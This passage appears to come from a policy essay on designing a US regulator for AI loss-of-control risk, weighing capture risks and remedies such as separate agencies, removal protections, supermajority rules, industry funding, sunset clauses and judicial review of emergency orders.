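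The dispute was about government purchasing, where courts usually give officials more freedom than when they regulate a private business. It still matters for a loss-of-control regulator. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so if unpredictability and distrust are enough to justify an order, an official could act against almost any developer. Michael is also building the Super Intelligence Force's system for reporting rogue AI behaviour, and a company may be less candid with someone who has called one of its competitors a "hostile party".

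But the government did all this without a loss-of-control regulator, and refusing to create one would leave the same powers in place. The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented these actions either, because it limits other federal restrictions only when they are based on an imminent catastrophic risk. The case is a stronger argument against emergency orders and licences than against a response plan.

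### Do design remedies work?

The most common remedy for regulatory capture is to separate the promotion of an industry from its oversight. This removes an obvious conflict, but the results have been mixed. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office found that restructuring at the new offshore safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. Even with a narrower mission, the FAA had too few experts to check Boeing's work. An AI office outside the Commerce Department would also need its own technical staff.

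The heads of many agencies used to serve fixed terms, and the President could remove them early only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer give it to commissions that issue binding rules or bring enforcement cases. The Federal Reserve is an exception because of its distinct history, so an AI agency could hardly qualify on the same grounds.

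Congress can still require Senate approval of an agency's leaders, a quorum, or a supermajority vote. On a commission divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would usually give the minority party a veto over an order against a disfavoured company. The same veto could block an urgent order against a dangerous model. One compromise would let the chair alone issue a short-term order and require a supermajority to extend it. The supermajority would have to be calculated from all seats, including empty ones, or a president could get around the rule by dismissing the other party's members.

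Outside funding protects an agency from a hostile Congress, but the funders may want something in return. Since 1992, drug companies have helped fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews in exchange for target deadlines. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the agency disputed the analysis. The evidence from Gujarat is more encouraging. The Accord's six companies could pay into a common fund, and a public official could assign the auditors.

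A sunset clause closes an agency on a set date unless Congress renews it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example, shows that this can work. Congress voted in 1978 to phase it out, and it closed at the end of 1984. But Congress can also keep postponing the date, as it has with the pause on safety rules for spaceflight passengers. A sunset clause is more useful if an outside body must report on the agency's record before each vote.

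Courts can stop an abuse, but often slowly. The California judgment came six months after Trump's announcement, and the other court then disagreed. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security. They can check a decision more easily when a statute specifies what officials must prove. The law in the California case required the Pentagon to find that milder measures were not reasonably available, and the judge could see that the record described none that it had considered. A statute on AI emergency orders could require the same finding.
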